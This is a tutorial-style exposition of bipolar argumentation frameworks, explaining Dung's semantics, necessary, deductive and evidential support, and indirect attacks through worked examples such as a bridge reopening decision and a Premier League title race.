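# Support relations, conjunctive subclaims and bipolar argumentation frameworks

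## The basic framework of arguments, attacks and supports

A bipolar argumentation framework is a graph of arguments joined by two relations, attack and support. Rules called semantics determine which arguments a reasoner may accept together. The idea belongs to formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to draw conclusions from conflicting arguments. Nouioua and Boutouhami (2023), in *Argumentation frameworks with necessities and their relationship with logic programs*, list text exploration, sorting comments in online debates and analysing social networks among its uses.

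A node in the graph can represent a full argument, with premises and a conclusion, or a single claim. The semantics use only the links between nodes, not what is inside them. This keeps the semantics simple but causes a problem when a claim rests on several subclaims, which are other claims offered as part of the case for it. The claim may require all of its subclaims to hold, or any one of them may be enough, and the semantics can distinguish these cases only if the graph records which applies.

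### Dung's attack-only framework

Bipolar frameworks extend a model that has no support relation. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a binary attack relation on that set. He wanted to formalise the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and he began with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker argues that their governments cannot negotiate because the second speaker's government does not recognise his. The second speaker answers that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that his government's refusal is justified because the other is a terrorist government. This new argument attacks the second speaker's answer, so the first speaker wins if the exchange stops there.

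Dung's definitions make that judgement precise.

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks any member.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. Dung calls the defended argument "acceptable" with respect to the set.
- An *admissible* set is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *complete* extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
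- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Dung finds the grounded extension using a function F that takes a set of arguments and returns every argument the set defends. He first applies F to the empty set. The result, F(∅), contains exactly the unattacked arguments, since only they need no defender. He then applies F to each result until no new arguments appear. In a finite graph, this process always stops. In the quarrel, F(∅) contains only the charge of terrorism. The next round adds the first speaker's opening argument, because the charge attacks its only attacker, and a further round changes nothing.

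Different semantics can give different extensions for the same graph. *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2013) gives an example with five arguments. Arguments a and b attack each other, b attacks c, and the remaining attacks form a ring in which c attacks d, d attacks e, and e attacks c. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {a} and {b, d}. Only {b, d} is stable, because {a} attacks nothing in the ring. Some graphs have no stable extension, the simplest being a single argument that attacks itself.

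The semantics can disagree only if a framework contains a cycle of attacks or an endless chain of them. Dung proved that a framework with no infinite sequence of arguments, each attacking the one before, has exactly one complete extension, which is also its grounded extension, its only preferred extension and its only stable one. Every finite graph without a cycle of attacks meets this condition, so all four semantics give the same result for it.

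### The labels in, out and undecided

The same results can take the form of labels, one for each argument:

- *in* (accepted) when all its attackers are out;
- *out* (rejected) when at least one attacker is in;
- *undecided* when neither condition holds.

Each labelling that obeys these conditions corresponds to one complete extension. The members of the extension are in, the arguments they attack are out, and the rest are undecided. If arguments A and B attack each other and have no other attackers, three labellings are possible: A is in and B is out, B is in and A is out, or both are undecided. The grounded extension corresponds to the labelling with both undecided.

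For claims with subclaims, the condition for *in* matters most. An argument is *in* exactly when all its attackers are *out*, so an argument with no attackers is always *in*. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex point out that Dung's framework guarantees that an unattacked argument is accepted under any semantics, and they ask whether this guarantee is desirable once the graph contains support.

The rule is sensible when each node is a full argument, because an objection to one of the premises is then an objection to the argument, and the graph will show it as an attack. The rule is much less sensible when the conclusion and each premise have their own nodes, because an objection to a premise then attacks only that premise's node.

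### The bridge example

Suppose engineers are deciding whether a bridge can reopen. Let C be the claim that it can. C needs three subclaims: the steel passed inspection, the piers have not moved, and the weight limit will be enforced. The weight limit needs some means of enforcement, and either cameras or a weigh station would be enough. There are also three objections. Each node in this graph is a single claim.

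| Node | Claim | Attacker | Supporters | Attack-only label | The same, with Y withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | The bridge can reopen | none | S1, S2, S3 | in | in |
| S1 | The steel passed inspection | none | none | in | in |
| S2 | The piers have not moved | X | none | in | out |
| S3 | The weight limit will be enforced | none | E1, E2 | in | in |
| E1 | Cameras will enforce it | Z | none | out | out |
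| E2 | A weigh station will enforce it | none | none | in | in |
| X | A survey found the piers displaced | Y | none | out | in |
| Y | The survey marker had been knocked | none | none | in | absent |
| Z | The cameras are broken | none | none | in | in |

In a diagram, C is at the top, with S1, S2 and S3 in the row below and E1 and E2 in the row below that. Plain arrows show support and run from S1, S2 and S3 to C, and from E1 and E2 to S3. Crossed arrows at the edges show attacks, none of them directly on C: Y attacks X, X attacks S2, and Z attacks E1.

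The two columns of labels come from applying Dung's rules after erasing the plain arrows. The attacks contain no cycle, so all his semantics agree. The longest chain of attacks runs from Y through X to S2. The first round gives F(∅) = {C, S1, S3, E2, Y, Z}. The second adds S2, because Y attacks X, its only attacker, and the third adds nothing. C is in, as it should be, but it entered in the first round, before the calculation had produced any result about the piers.

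The fault appears when Y is withdrawn. X then has no attacker and is in, so S2 is out. The engineers no longer have any ground for saying that the piers have not moved, and a survey indicates that they have. Yet C is still in, because nothing attacks it and, with the supports erased, nothing connects it to S2. Refuting Y has the same effect as withdrawing it, since X is in either way. The fault is specific to this graph, since an attack-only graph can express C's dependence on S2 through extra arguments and attacks.

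### Why defence does not replace support

In Dung's framework, if b attacks a, then an argument that attacks b helps a. Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2004), in *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks*, note that this is the only form support can take there, so support depends on the attack relation. They do not think this is necessarily bad, and say that many systems work this way. But an argument can plainly help another without attacking any of its attackers.

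Nouioua and Boutouhami illustrate it with a computer science department's meeting to schedule exams. One person argues that students have covered only the basics of automata theory, so its exam cannot take place soon. Another argues that all exams normally fall in the same week and that the others are due soon. These two arguments attack each other. A third remark is that the automata theory teacher was absent several times.

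The remark about the teacher's absences favours postponing the exam, since it helps to explain why the students are behind. To treat it as a defence, though, we would have to say that it attacks the argument about exam week, and a teacher's absences are no evidence against holding exams together.

Under Dung's rules, the graph without the invented attack has two preferred extensions, one favouring postponement and the other favouring the common exam week. The remark belongs to both, so it does not affect the choice between them. With the invented attack, the exam-week argument is rejected and the only preferred extension favours postponement. In an attack-only graph, the remark therefore has either no weight or decisive weight against an argument that it does not contradict.

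A dialogue in Amgoud and colleagues contains both kinds of help. Reporters are discussing whether to publish some information about a person. One argues that the information is important, so they must publish it. Another objects that the person is private and has not agreed. Someone replies that she is a minister, and so a public figure. The dispute then turns to whether she has resigned, and ends with the news that the head of government refused her resignation. Separately, someone says that the information is important because it concerns public health. The minister argument defends publication by attacking the objection, while the public-health argument attacks nothing. If the minister argument is removed, the argument for publishing is labelled out under Dung's rules, but removing the public-health argument does not change that label.

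Defence is even less useful in the bridge example, because C has no attacker for S1, S2 or S3 to defend it against.

### Adding a support relation

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, extended Dung's model with a second relation. A bipolar argumentation framework (BAF) is a triple ⟨A, R_att, R_sup⟩, where A is a set of arguments, R_att is a binary relation on A for attack (called "defeat" in the 2005 paper), and R_sup is a binary relation on A for support. The two relations are independent, meaning that neither is derived from the other. Amgoud and colleagues had set out the same triple a year earlier and observed that removing the support relation yields Dung's framework.

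The bridge example as a BAF is:

- A = {C, S1, S2, S3, E1, E2, X, Y, Z}
- R_att = {(X, S2), (Y, X), (Z, E1)}
- R_sup = {(S1, C), (S2, C), (S3, C), (E1, S3), (E2, S3)}

This definition leaves open what happens to b when a supports b and a is defeated. The early work deliberately kept the support relation general. Nouioua and Boutouhami object that this generality sometimes produces counterintuitive conclusions, because the right interaction between attacks and supports depends on what support means. There are now several more specific interpretations, including deductive, necessary and evidential support.

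The other gap is that the triple does not record how supporters combine. Each support link joins a single argument to another, so the pairs (S1, C), (S2, C) and (S3, C) have the same form as (E1, S3) and (E2, S3), although C needs all of its supporters and S3 needs only one. A reader who has R_sup but not the story about the bridge cannot recover this difference.

### Linked and convergent premises

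Informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, has names for this contrast. Premises are *linked* when they work together to support a conclusion and *convergent* when they support it separately. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (Hitchcock, 2014) traces the distinction to a 1977 textbook by Stephen Thomas and gives an example of each. The linked argument concludes that there is no life on Mars because the planet's atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium and would not be if there were life there. Neither premise leads to the conclusion without the other. The convergent argument opposes capital punishment by citing human rights codes, the impossibility of reversing an execution and the adequacy of prison as a deterrent. A reader who rejects the point about deterrence can still weigh the other two.

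Other cases are hard to classify. *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure* (Yu, 2025) discusses an example from the logician James Freeman: his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down, so he has been swimming. Both readings are reasonable. Yu also reviews five tests collected by Douglas Walton, which check whether the conclusion loses all support or merely has too little when one premise is false or unproved. Hitchcock thinks that for some arguments there may be no fact about which reading is correct.

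The tests can classify the same premises differently, as the bridge example shows. Under Walton's test of falsity and insufficient support, premises are linked if the falsity of one leaves the conclusion without enough support. By that test S1, S2 and S3 are linked, while E1 and E2 are convergent, as the example requires. Freeman's own criterion is syntactic: premises are linked if the inference rule behind them contains a variable that appears in at least two premises and not in the conclusion. Hitchcock (2015), in *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage*, points out that the step from several statements to their conjunction has no such variable, so it is convergent by Freeman's criterion, even though the conjunction fails if any one statement is false. A bare list of three requirements for reopening a bridge would seem to be convergent by that criterion too. Walton's test is the better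 guide for modelling here, because an evaluation has to get right whether the claim survives the loss of one subclaim.

However, the test has to be applied before the labels are known. Yu objects that tests of this kind implicitly assume true premises, and E1 is an example, because its cameras are broken. Anyone who takes that into account and then imagines the weigh station gone will find S3 with no support left, and may wrongly conclude that S3 needed both. Which subclaims a claim needs is a matter of structure, so the modeller should settle it first, treating every subclaim as still open.

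"Convergent" is also a little weaker than the relation between E1 and E2 in the example. Hitchcock distinguishes separate reasons within a single argument, which may each be weak and persuade only in combination, from separate arguments for the same conclusion, which should each be evaluated alone. Cameras and a weigh station are alternatives in the stronger sense, since either is enough. An evaluation whose only outcomes are accepted, rejected and undecided can handle such alternatives directly, but it has no scale for adding up several weak reasons.

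### The correct verdicts

When all nine claims are considered, C, the claim that the bridge can reopen, is accepted because all three of its requirements hold. The steel passed inspection, and nobody disputes this. A survey suggested that the piers had moved, but someone had knocked the survey marker, so the finding does not count and the subclaim about the piers is accepted. The cameras are broken, but the weigh station can still be used to enforce the weight limit.

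If the engineers withdraw the claim about the marker, the survey finding is accepted and S2 is rejected. S1 and S3 are unaffected, but C is rejected because it needs all three.

A method for evaluating supported claims should return both verdicts, but two simple rules each get one wrong. If the method requires every supporter to survive, it rejects C when the broken cameras defeat S3, even though the bridge can reopen. If it requires only one surviving supporter, S1 and S3 keep C accepted even after the survey has shown that the piers moved.

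## Deciding what a support link means

Both of those rules fail because they treat every support link alike. The modeller has to settle what each link means before calculating anything, and two questions do most of the work. For a link from a to b:

- Suppose someone refutes a, while b's other supporters all stand. Does b fall?
- Suppose someone refutes b. Does a fall?

A claim falls if nobody could consistently go on accepting it. A claim that only becomes less convincing has not fallen.

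| Refute a: does b fall? | Refute b: does a fall? | Reading of the link |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | necessary |
| no | yes | deductive |
| yes | yes | both necessary and deductive |
| no | no | general or evidential |

If b can still be accepted when a alone fails, the next test is whether b can be accepted when all its supporters fail. If it cannot, b needs at least one of them, and evidential support expresses this. The test also matters for deductive links, because a supporter can be sufficient for b and also belong to a group from which b needs at least one member.

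### The lamp, the scholarship and Liverpool's last match

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex give a short dialogue in which the first question is enough to determine what the support link means. One person says that the room is dark, so he will light the lamp. A second replies that the electric meter does not work, and a third adds that the electrician has detected a failure. Here "the meter works" supports "the lamp will light". The lamp cannot light without a working meter, but it may stay dark even with one, for example because the bulb is dead. The link is therefore a necessary support, and the electrician's finding counts against both claims.

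The classification is less stable in their scholarship example. A degree with honours supports getting a scholarship, and a bad mark rules out honours. If honours are the only route to the scholarship, the link is necessary and the bad mark rules out the scholarship too. If students with modest incomes also qualify, a student without honours may still get the scholarship, so the link is no longer necessary. But a student who has been refused one cannot have honours, since honours would have been enough, so the link is now deductive. Because adding a second route changes how the first is classified, the modeller needs to know every route to a claim before classifying any of them.

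The third case, about football, comes from *A survey of different approaches to support in argumentation systems* (Cohen, Gottifredi and colleagues, 2013), which adapts it from earlier work on deductive support. Liverpool win the Premier League if they win their last match or if Manchester United fail to win theirs. The two teams are not playing each other. Each result supports the claim that Liverpool win the league. Both links are deductive by the two questions. For example, Liverpool can lose their match and still win the league, but if they did not win the league, they cannot have won the match.

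Cohen and colleagues then try both readings on two sets of results.

| Last matches | Do Liverpool win the league? | Verdict with necessary links | Verdict with deductive links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool lose, United do not win | yes | no | yes |
| Liverpool lose, United win | no | no | yes |

Necessary links fail in the first row because they require both results. Deductive links fail in the second because they make each result sufficient but don't specify what happens when neither occurs. Nothing attacks the claim about the league directly, so it remains accepted by default. Cohen and colleagues object that one new attack should not force a modeller to reinterpret the links, and they blame the lack of guidelines for representing knowledge in abstract systems.

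They suggest splitting the claim into "Liverpool win the league by winning their last match" and "Liverpool win the league because United did not win". Each new claim has one supporter, which is necessary for it. This gives the right result when United fail to win, and both claims are correctly rejected when United do win. But the graph no longer has a node for the plain claim that Liverpool win the league. A larger argument that relied on that claim would have to recover it from the two versions, and would again need a way to express "at least one of these".

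In the bridge example, the links from S1, S2 and S3 to C are necessary. The links from E1 and E2 to S3 are like the football results. If the weight limit will not be enforced, then neither cameras nor a weigh station will enforce it, so both links are deductive. But S3 also fails if E1 and E2 both fail, and the deductive reading leaves that out.

### Where the four readings come from

General support is the unconstrained relation in Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex's 2005 framework. Polberg (2014), in *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, notes that it has little effect, because an argument can be accepted without its supporter and the links are used only to derive indirect attacks and stricter tests of coherence. It is most useful for a first transcription of a discussion, when an annotator can tell that a remark is favourable but not what would follow from refuting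 it. For example, the remark about the automata theory teacher's absences favours postponing the exam, but the exam could need postponing even if she had never missed a class, and holding it on time would not show that she had been there. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Representing and Extracting Support via Complement-based Argumentation Frameworks*, call the general notion problematic, and Prakken found counterexamples when he tried to build some bipolar frameworks, even ones with deductive support, from structured arguments.

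Oren and Norman proposed evidential support in 2008. They distinguished *prima facie* arguments, which need no support, from standard arguments, which need a chain of support links from prima facie ones. A standard argument without such a chain cannot be accepted, and its attacks do not count. Evidential support suits settings with a burden of proof. *Revisiting Support in Abstract Argumentation Systems* (Polberg and Oren, 2014) mentions criminal trials, where an accusation needs evidence before anyone has to rebut it, and medical diagnosis, which needs symptoms or test results.

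In *Support in abstract argumentation*, Boella, Gabbay and colleagues (2010) defined deductive support so that if a supports b, accepting a means accepting b, and rejecting b means rejecting a. They were responding to Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, whose rules let an attack on one supporter count against the supported claim even when another supporter was enough, as in the Liverpool case. Boella and colleagues aim to show that Dung's theory can already express a support relation, and take no position on whether argumentation needs one. They also allow an argument to attack the support link itself. If such an attack succeeds, a can be accepted even though b is rejected. Deductive support works best when a claim has several sufficient grounds, or when refuting the claim should count against everything that implies it.

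Nouioua and Risch introduced necessary support in the same year. If a necessarily supports b, then b can be accepted only if a is. According to Cohen and colleagues, Nouioua and Risch wanted a relation that would combine with attacks to produce further attacks of exactly the same kind as direct ones, and that would keep accepted sets admissible. In 2011 they added a kind of induced attack missing from the first version and extended the relation to necessity sets, where a claim can be accepted only if at least one member of the set is. Necessary support is the natural choice for preconditions, such as a working meter or an inspected bridge.

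### Necessary support is deductive support reversed

If a is necessary for b, then anyone who accepts b has to accept a. Saying that b deductively supports a means the same thing, so a modeller can turn one relation into the other by reversing the arrow. For example, "the meter works" is necessary for "the lamp will light", so "the lamp will light" deductively supports "the meter works".

The reversed arrow records a commitment rather than evidence. By the same rule, C deductively supports S2, because anyone who says that the bridge can reopen is committed to the piers not having moved. But the claim that the bridge can reopen is no reason to believe anything about the piers.

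Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex proved that the reversal also carries over to the indirect attacks that each reading induces, so one graph can hold both kinds of link. For the bridge, the modeller reverses the three links into C, so they run from C to S1, S2 and S3, and leaves the links from E1 and E2 to S3 as they are. All five are then deductive. The graph still doesn't record that S3 needs E1 or E2. If the weigh station closes while the cameras are broken, S3 stays in, because a deductive link doesn't defeat its target when its source fails, as in the Liverpool example.

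Circular support is an exception to the duality. If two claims are each necessary for the other and nothing else bears on them, Nouioua and Risch rule the cycle out, because a claim that depends on itself begs the question. Reversing the arrows gives two claims that deductively support each other, and both are accepted under Dung's rules. Polberg points out that evidential systems and frameworks with necessities both discard support cycles, whereas bipolar frameworks with general or deductive support allow them. She thinks there are arguments for either policy. The stricter policy seems safer for a modeller who is checking whether a case rests on anything outside itself.

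### Several supporters of one claim

The meaning given to a support link matters most when a claim has more than one supporter. Suppose a and c each have a support link to b, and nothing attacks b directly.

| Reading | What b requires | a rejected, c accepted | a and c both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | both a and c | b is rejected | b is rejected |
| Deductive | nothing, but a or c alone is sufficient | b is accepted | b can still be accepted |
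| Evidential | at least one of a and c | b can be accepted | b is rejected |
| General | nothing | b can be accepted | b can still be accepted |

The evidential row assumes that b is a standard argument. If b is prima facie, it needs neither supporter. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex describe evidential support as a weak kind of necessary support, because b needs only a or c, whereas necessary support requires both.

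The football case fits the evidential row. If the claim about the league is a standard argument and the two match results are prima facie arguments, Liverpool are champions when United fail to win, and are not when both supporting arguments are defeated. The same reading works for S3, which the cameras and weigh station support, but not for C, which would be accepted with only the steel subclaim to support it.

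### Evidential support on a small graph

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex illustrate the evidential rules with four arguments. A medical dispute fits their graph:

- a: the patient remembers the same shadow on last year's X-ray;
- b: the shadow is an old scar;
- c: a radiologist compared both X-rays and found that the shadow is new;
- d: the patient has pneumonia.

Here a supports b, and c supports d. There are two attacks, from b to d and from c to a.

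An attack counts only if a chain of support links connects the attacker to a prima facie argument, so the outcome depends on which arguments are prima facie. To accept d, a set of arguments must supply a chain of support for d and break every chain that ends in an attack on d. It can break a chain by attacking the attacker itself or an earlier argument in the chain, since the attacker then loses that support.

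| Prima facie arguments | Backed attack on d | Largest acceptable set |
|---|---|---|
| c | none, because b has no backing | c, d |
| a, c | the chain from a to b, which c breaks at a | c, d |
| a, b, c | b alone, which nothing attacks | b, c |

In the middle row, nothing attacks the scar claim directly, but it is not accepted because its only supporter has been defeated. Under Dung's rules, with the support links erased, b would be accepted and would defeat d. The last row shows that a modeller can restore Dung's result by declaring b prima facie. If every argument is prima facie, the support links have no effect, so the evidential method is only as good as the decision about which claims may stand without backing.

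Oren and Norman's full system also allows several arguments to support or attack another jointly. It includes a special argument η (eta), which represents the environment, and the prima facie arguments are the ones that η supports. Nothing supports or attacks η, and it attacks nothing. Polberg and Oren give a corrected definition of backing: an argument x has evidential support from a set S if

- x is η; or
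- some non-empty subset of S supports x, and each member of that subset has evidential support from S without x.

The second clause removes x so that an argument cannot help to back itself. An equivalent but more readable test is whether there is a sequence of arguments, starting with η and ending with x, in which each later argument has a supporting set among the earlier ones.

The correction concerns conjunctive subclaims. Suppose that a and b jointly support c, and that η supports each of them. The set {η, a, b} should then support c, but the 2008 definition counted c as unsupported because it removed the wrong argument at each step. To check a, it removed a from the set, leaving {η, b}. To check η, it then removed η, leaving {b}, which could not support η. Polberg and Oren's version avoids this because every set supports η.

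### Combining evidential and necessary support

In 2013, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex argued that a single bipolar framework could not handle evidential support together with necessary or deductive support. Their counterexample adds one supporter, e, to the four-argument graph. In the medical story, e is a note in the hospital file that records the scar. Argument e supports b, and a, c and e are prima facie.

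On the evidential reading, c defeats a, the patient's memory, but e, the note, still supports b, the claim about the scar. So b is accepted and d is rejected, and the accepted arguments are b, c and e. On the necessary reading, b needs both a and e, so it is rejected along with a, and the accepted arguments are c, d and e. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about pneumonia from the same links, and neither adding attacks nor reversing arrows removes the difference.

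This argument is sound for links between pairs of arguments. Polberg and Oren's answer depends on necessity sets. If a and e each have a separate necessary link to b, then b needs both, but if they form the single necessity set {a, e}, b needs at least one of them. The accepted arguments then become b, c and e, as on the evidential reading.

More generally, they compare how the two systems combine sets of supporters. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the sets linked to a claim:

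- In a framework with necessities, the claim needs at least one member of every set, so its condition is a conjunction of disjunctions.
- In an evidential system, the claim needs every member of at least one set, so its condition is a disjunction of conjunctions.

A link from {a, b} to c means "a or b" in the framework with necessities and "a and b" in the evidential framework. Taken together, the links to c give a formula in conjunctive normal form in the first framework and disjunctive normal form in the second. Any formula in one form has an equivalent in the other.

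To translate necessities into evidential support, Polberg and Oren keep the arguments and attacks and add η. If a claim has no necessity sets, η supports it. Otherwise, every selection of one member from each of its necessity sets becomes a supporting set. A claim with the necessity sets {a, b} and {c} therefore has two supporting sets, {a, c} and {b, c}.

For the bridge, C has the necessity sets {S1}, {S2} and {S3}. There is only one way to choose one member from each, so C gets the single supporting set {S1, S2, S3}. S3 has one necessity set, {E1, E2}, so it gets two supporting sets, {E1} and {E2}. The other seven claims receive support from η. Both notations distinguish requirements from alternatives.

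Polberg and Oren proved that a set is an admissible, complete, grounded, preferred or stable extension of the original framework exactly when the same set with η added is an extension of the same type in the translation. But the translation can get large, since a claim with ten requirements, each with two alternatives, would get 1,024 supporting sets. Giving each requirement its own node, as S3 has in the bridge example, avoids this because each node then covers only the alternatives for its own requirement.

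Polberg and Oren's translation in the other direction covers only evidential systems in which each attack comes from a single argument. A necessity framework has no joint attacks, and expressing them would require adding artificial arguments. A necessity framework would also accept by default an argument that has no support in the evidential system, so they make such an argument necessary for itself. This creates a support cycle, which prevents the argument from being accepted. They conclude that the evidential framework is a good candidate for handling all the kinds of support together, although their 2014 proofs cover only the necessary and evidential kinds.

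### Support as the mirror image of attack

Under all of these readings, support expresses what an argument requires or implies. In *Bipolar Abstract Argumentation with Dual Attacks and Supports* (2020), Potyka instead proposes that changing an attack into a support should simply invert its effect. His example is a decision about closing schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. Argument A, that parents may turn to older relatives for childcare and expose them to infection, attacks closure. Argument B, that slowing the virus is vital to keep the health system from collapsing, supports it.

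Translating deductive support into attacks decides this case in favour of A. Since A attacks closure and B implies closure, A also attacks B, and both B and closure are out. Potyka objects that this would happen even if thousands of undisputed arguments supported closure.

He compares three ways of assigning the labels in, out and undecided, which differ when an argument has both accepted attackers and accepted supporters:

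- *Deductive labellings* do not allow the situation to arise. An accepted attacker forces closure out and an accepted supporter forces it in, so A and B cannot both be in.
- *S-deductive labellings* allow A and B both to be in, and closure is then undecided.
- *M-deductive labellings* go by the majority of accepted attackers and supporters, with a tie leaving the argument undecided.

The deductive version is symmetrical but too permissive. It allows ten labellings of this three-argument graph, including one that rejects everything. The s-deductive version allows three: A wins, B wins, or both are accepted and closure is undecided. The m-deductive version allows the same three, but the two versions diverge when the numbers of accepted attackers and supporters are unequal. If two accepted arguments attack closure and one supports it, closure is undecided under the s-deductive version but out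 under the m-deductive version. Without support links, both reduce to Dung's stable semantics.

Potyka designed these labellings for weighing pros and cons, and they give the wrong answer when the supporters are requirements. Under both the s-deductive and m-deductive rules, an argument with no attackers can't be undecided, and it can be out only if all its supporters are out. When the engineers withdraw Y and the survey defeats S2, S1 and S3 still support C and nothing attacks it, so both methods label the bridge safe to reopen.

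## Working out the indirect attacks that support creates

Deductive and necessary support usually affect a verdict by creating attacks that nobody stated. In the lamp dialogue, the electrician's finding directly attacks only the claim about the meter, but it also counts against the claim that the lamp will light. The standard method adds this indirect attack to the graph and then applies Dung's rules.

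### Four path shapes

An indirect attack from a to b combines one direct attack with a chain of support links, via a third argument, c. In the table, a → b means that a attacks b directly, and a ⇒ b means that one or more support links lead from a to b.

| Indirect attack from a to b | Path | Reading of support behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported attack | a ⇒ c and c → b | deductive |
| Mediated attack | a → c and b ⇒ c | deductive |
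| Secondary attack | a → c and c ⇒ b | necessary |
| Inherited attack | c ⇒ a and c → b | necessary |

The last two together are the extended attacks.

Suppose that a deductively supports c, and c attacks b. Anyone who accepts a must accept c and therefore reject b, so there is a supported attack from a to b. Now suppose instead that a attacks c, and b deductively supports c. Anyone who accepts a must reject c, and must therefore also reject b, because accepting b would require accepting c. This is a mediated attack from a to b.

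Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex illustrate supported and mediated attacks by extending their scholarship example. A student who hands in a blank paper gets a bad mark, and a bad mark rules out honours. Very good marks in every test would guarantee honours. The blank paper therefore makes a supported attack on honours, and the bad mark makes a mediated attack on the claim about very good marks. With these two attacks added, the accepted claims are the blank paper, the bad mark, the modest income and the scholarship.

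Checking for mediated attacks also finds conflicts that a check for direct attacks would miss. Neither "she had a bad mark" nor "she had very good marks in every test" directly attacks the other, but the first attacks honours and the second supports it. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex call a set of arguments "safe" if it never both attacks and supports the same argument. They proved that, under deductive support, a set is safe exactly when it contains no direct or mediated attack.

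With necessary support, accepting the supported claim commits you to accepting its supporter, rather than the reverse. If a attacks c and b needs c, accepting a means rejecting c and therefore b, as with the electrician and the lamp, so a makes a secondary attack on b. For the inherited attack, suppose that "the meter works" attacks "the supply to the house has been cut". Anyone who says that the lamp will light is committed to a working meter, so the claim about the lamp also attacks the claim about the supply.

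The general bipolar framework, which left the meaning of support open, used supported and secondary attacks together. This can go wrong because, as the table shows, supported attacks require a supporter to be sufficient and secondary attacks require it to be necessary, so a modeller who uses them together treats every supporter as sufficient and necessary. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which describes a system for building norms into learning agents, still defines its bipolar frameworks with these two kinds of attack. Prakken separately found counterexamples to supported attacks when the nodes are arguments with internal structure.

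### One name for several paths

The names in the table are common but not universal, so checking the path is safer than relying on the name. The Pinocchio paper calls a secondary attack an "indirect attack". *A Principle-based Approach to Bipolar Argumentation* (Yu and van der Torre, 2020) uses "extended attack" only for the inherited kind, whereas Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex also use it for secondary and direct attacks.

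*On the Semantics of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2020) has a more serious clash in terminology. For deductive support, it uses "supported" and "mediated" as the table does, but for necessary support, it calls the table's secondary attacks "supported" and the inherited attacks "mediated".

Their tennis example shows how much indirect attacks depend on the path between arguments. Wind attacks rain, because it does not rain when it is windy. Rain supports a wet court, and a wet court attacks playing tennis.

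- If the support is necessary, the wind attacks the wet court through the rain. The accepted claims are that it is windy and that we play.
- If the support is deductive, the rain attacks playing through the wet court. The accepted claims are that it is windy and that the court is wet, so we do not play.

Alfano and colleagues would call the new attack a "supported attack" in both cases. Someone who combined the definition from one half of the paper with the reading from the other would get the wrong decision about tennis.

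The deductive result has the same fault as in the Liverpool example, because the court counts as wet by default even though the wind has defeated the only reason to think it is wet.

### From a bipolar graph to an attack-only graph

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what each support link means.
2. Reverse every necessary link, so that all the links are deductive.
3. Add the supported and mediated attacks. Then apply the same two rules to the new attacks, and continue until they produce nothing new.
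4. Delete the support links.
5. Apply one of Dung's semantics to what remains.

Step 2 relies on the duality between the two readings. If all the links are necessary, a modeller can leave them as they are and add secondary and inherited attacks in step 3. Step 3 always terminates on a finite graph, since there are finitely many pairs of arguments to join.

A small graph from Yu and van der Torre isolates the effect of how support is read. It has two pairs of mutually attacking arguments and one support link between the pairs. Suppose dinner is fish or beef, the wine is white or red, and "fish" supports "white". Without the support link there are four preferred extensions, one for each combination of food and wine.

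| Reading of the link from fish to white | Indirect attacks | Combination ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive: fish requires white wine | fish and red attack each other | fish with red |
| Necessary: white wine requires fish | beef and white attack each other | beef with white |

Either way, the link removes one combination and leaves three. It gives no reason to prefer fish to beef, because under these readings support only restricts which arguments can be accepted together. Yu and van der Torre note that support has no effect when the graph contains no attacks.

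### A conflict that one pass misses

The rules in step 3 sometimes have to be applied more than once. In the scholarship example, the blank paper also rules out very good marks in every test. Neither rule produces this attack on the first pass, because the path between the two claims has a support link at each end.

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex give the general case with four arguments. Argument a supports x, x attacks c, and b supports c, with both supports deductive. Accepting a means accepting x, which means rejecting c and therefore b, so a and b conflict. The first pass adds a supported attack from a to c and a mediated attack from x to b, but nothing between a and b. The set {a, b} is therefore conflict-free in the resulting graph, although anyone who accepts both a and b must also accept both x and c.

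On a second pass, a now attacks c and b supports c, so the mediated rule adds the missing attack from a to b. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex also define a *super-mediated attack* from a to b, which occurs when a makes a direct or supported attack on some argument that b supports. They proved that direct, supported and super-mediated attacks are exactly the attacks that repeated passes produce, so there is no need to look for longer patterns.

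In their four-argument graph the omission is harmless to the final labels. Nothing attacks a or x, so both are in and b is out with or without the extra attack. It matters if x and c attack each other. Suppose that people disagree about where a court hearing will be:

- a: the hearing is at the Old Bailey;
- x: the hearing is in London;
- b: the hearing is at Leeds Crown Court;
- c: the hearing is in Leeds.

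After one pass, a and c attack each other, and so do b and x, but there is no attack between a and b. The set {a, b} is therefore conflict-free, and it attacks everything outside it, so it is a stable extension. Accepting this set means placing the hearing at two courts in different cities while rejecting both cities. The second pass makes a and b attack each other, which leaves {a, x} and {b, c} as the only stable extensions.

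The same example works for necessary support, because a hearing at the Old Bailey has to be in London. If we use only the secondary and inherited attacks from the first pass, we again accept both courts and neither city.

### Coalitions, closure and self-attack

We can find all these attacks without repeated passes by first grouping each argument a with everything it supports, directly or through a chain. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex call this set the *coalition* of a, written here as K(a). One coalition attacks another if any member of the first directly attacks any member of the second.

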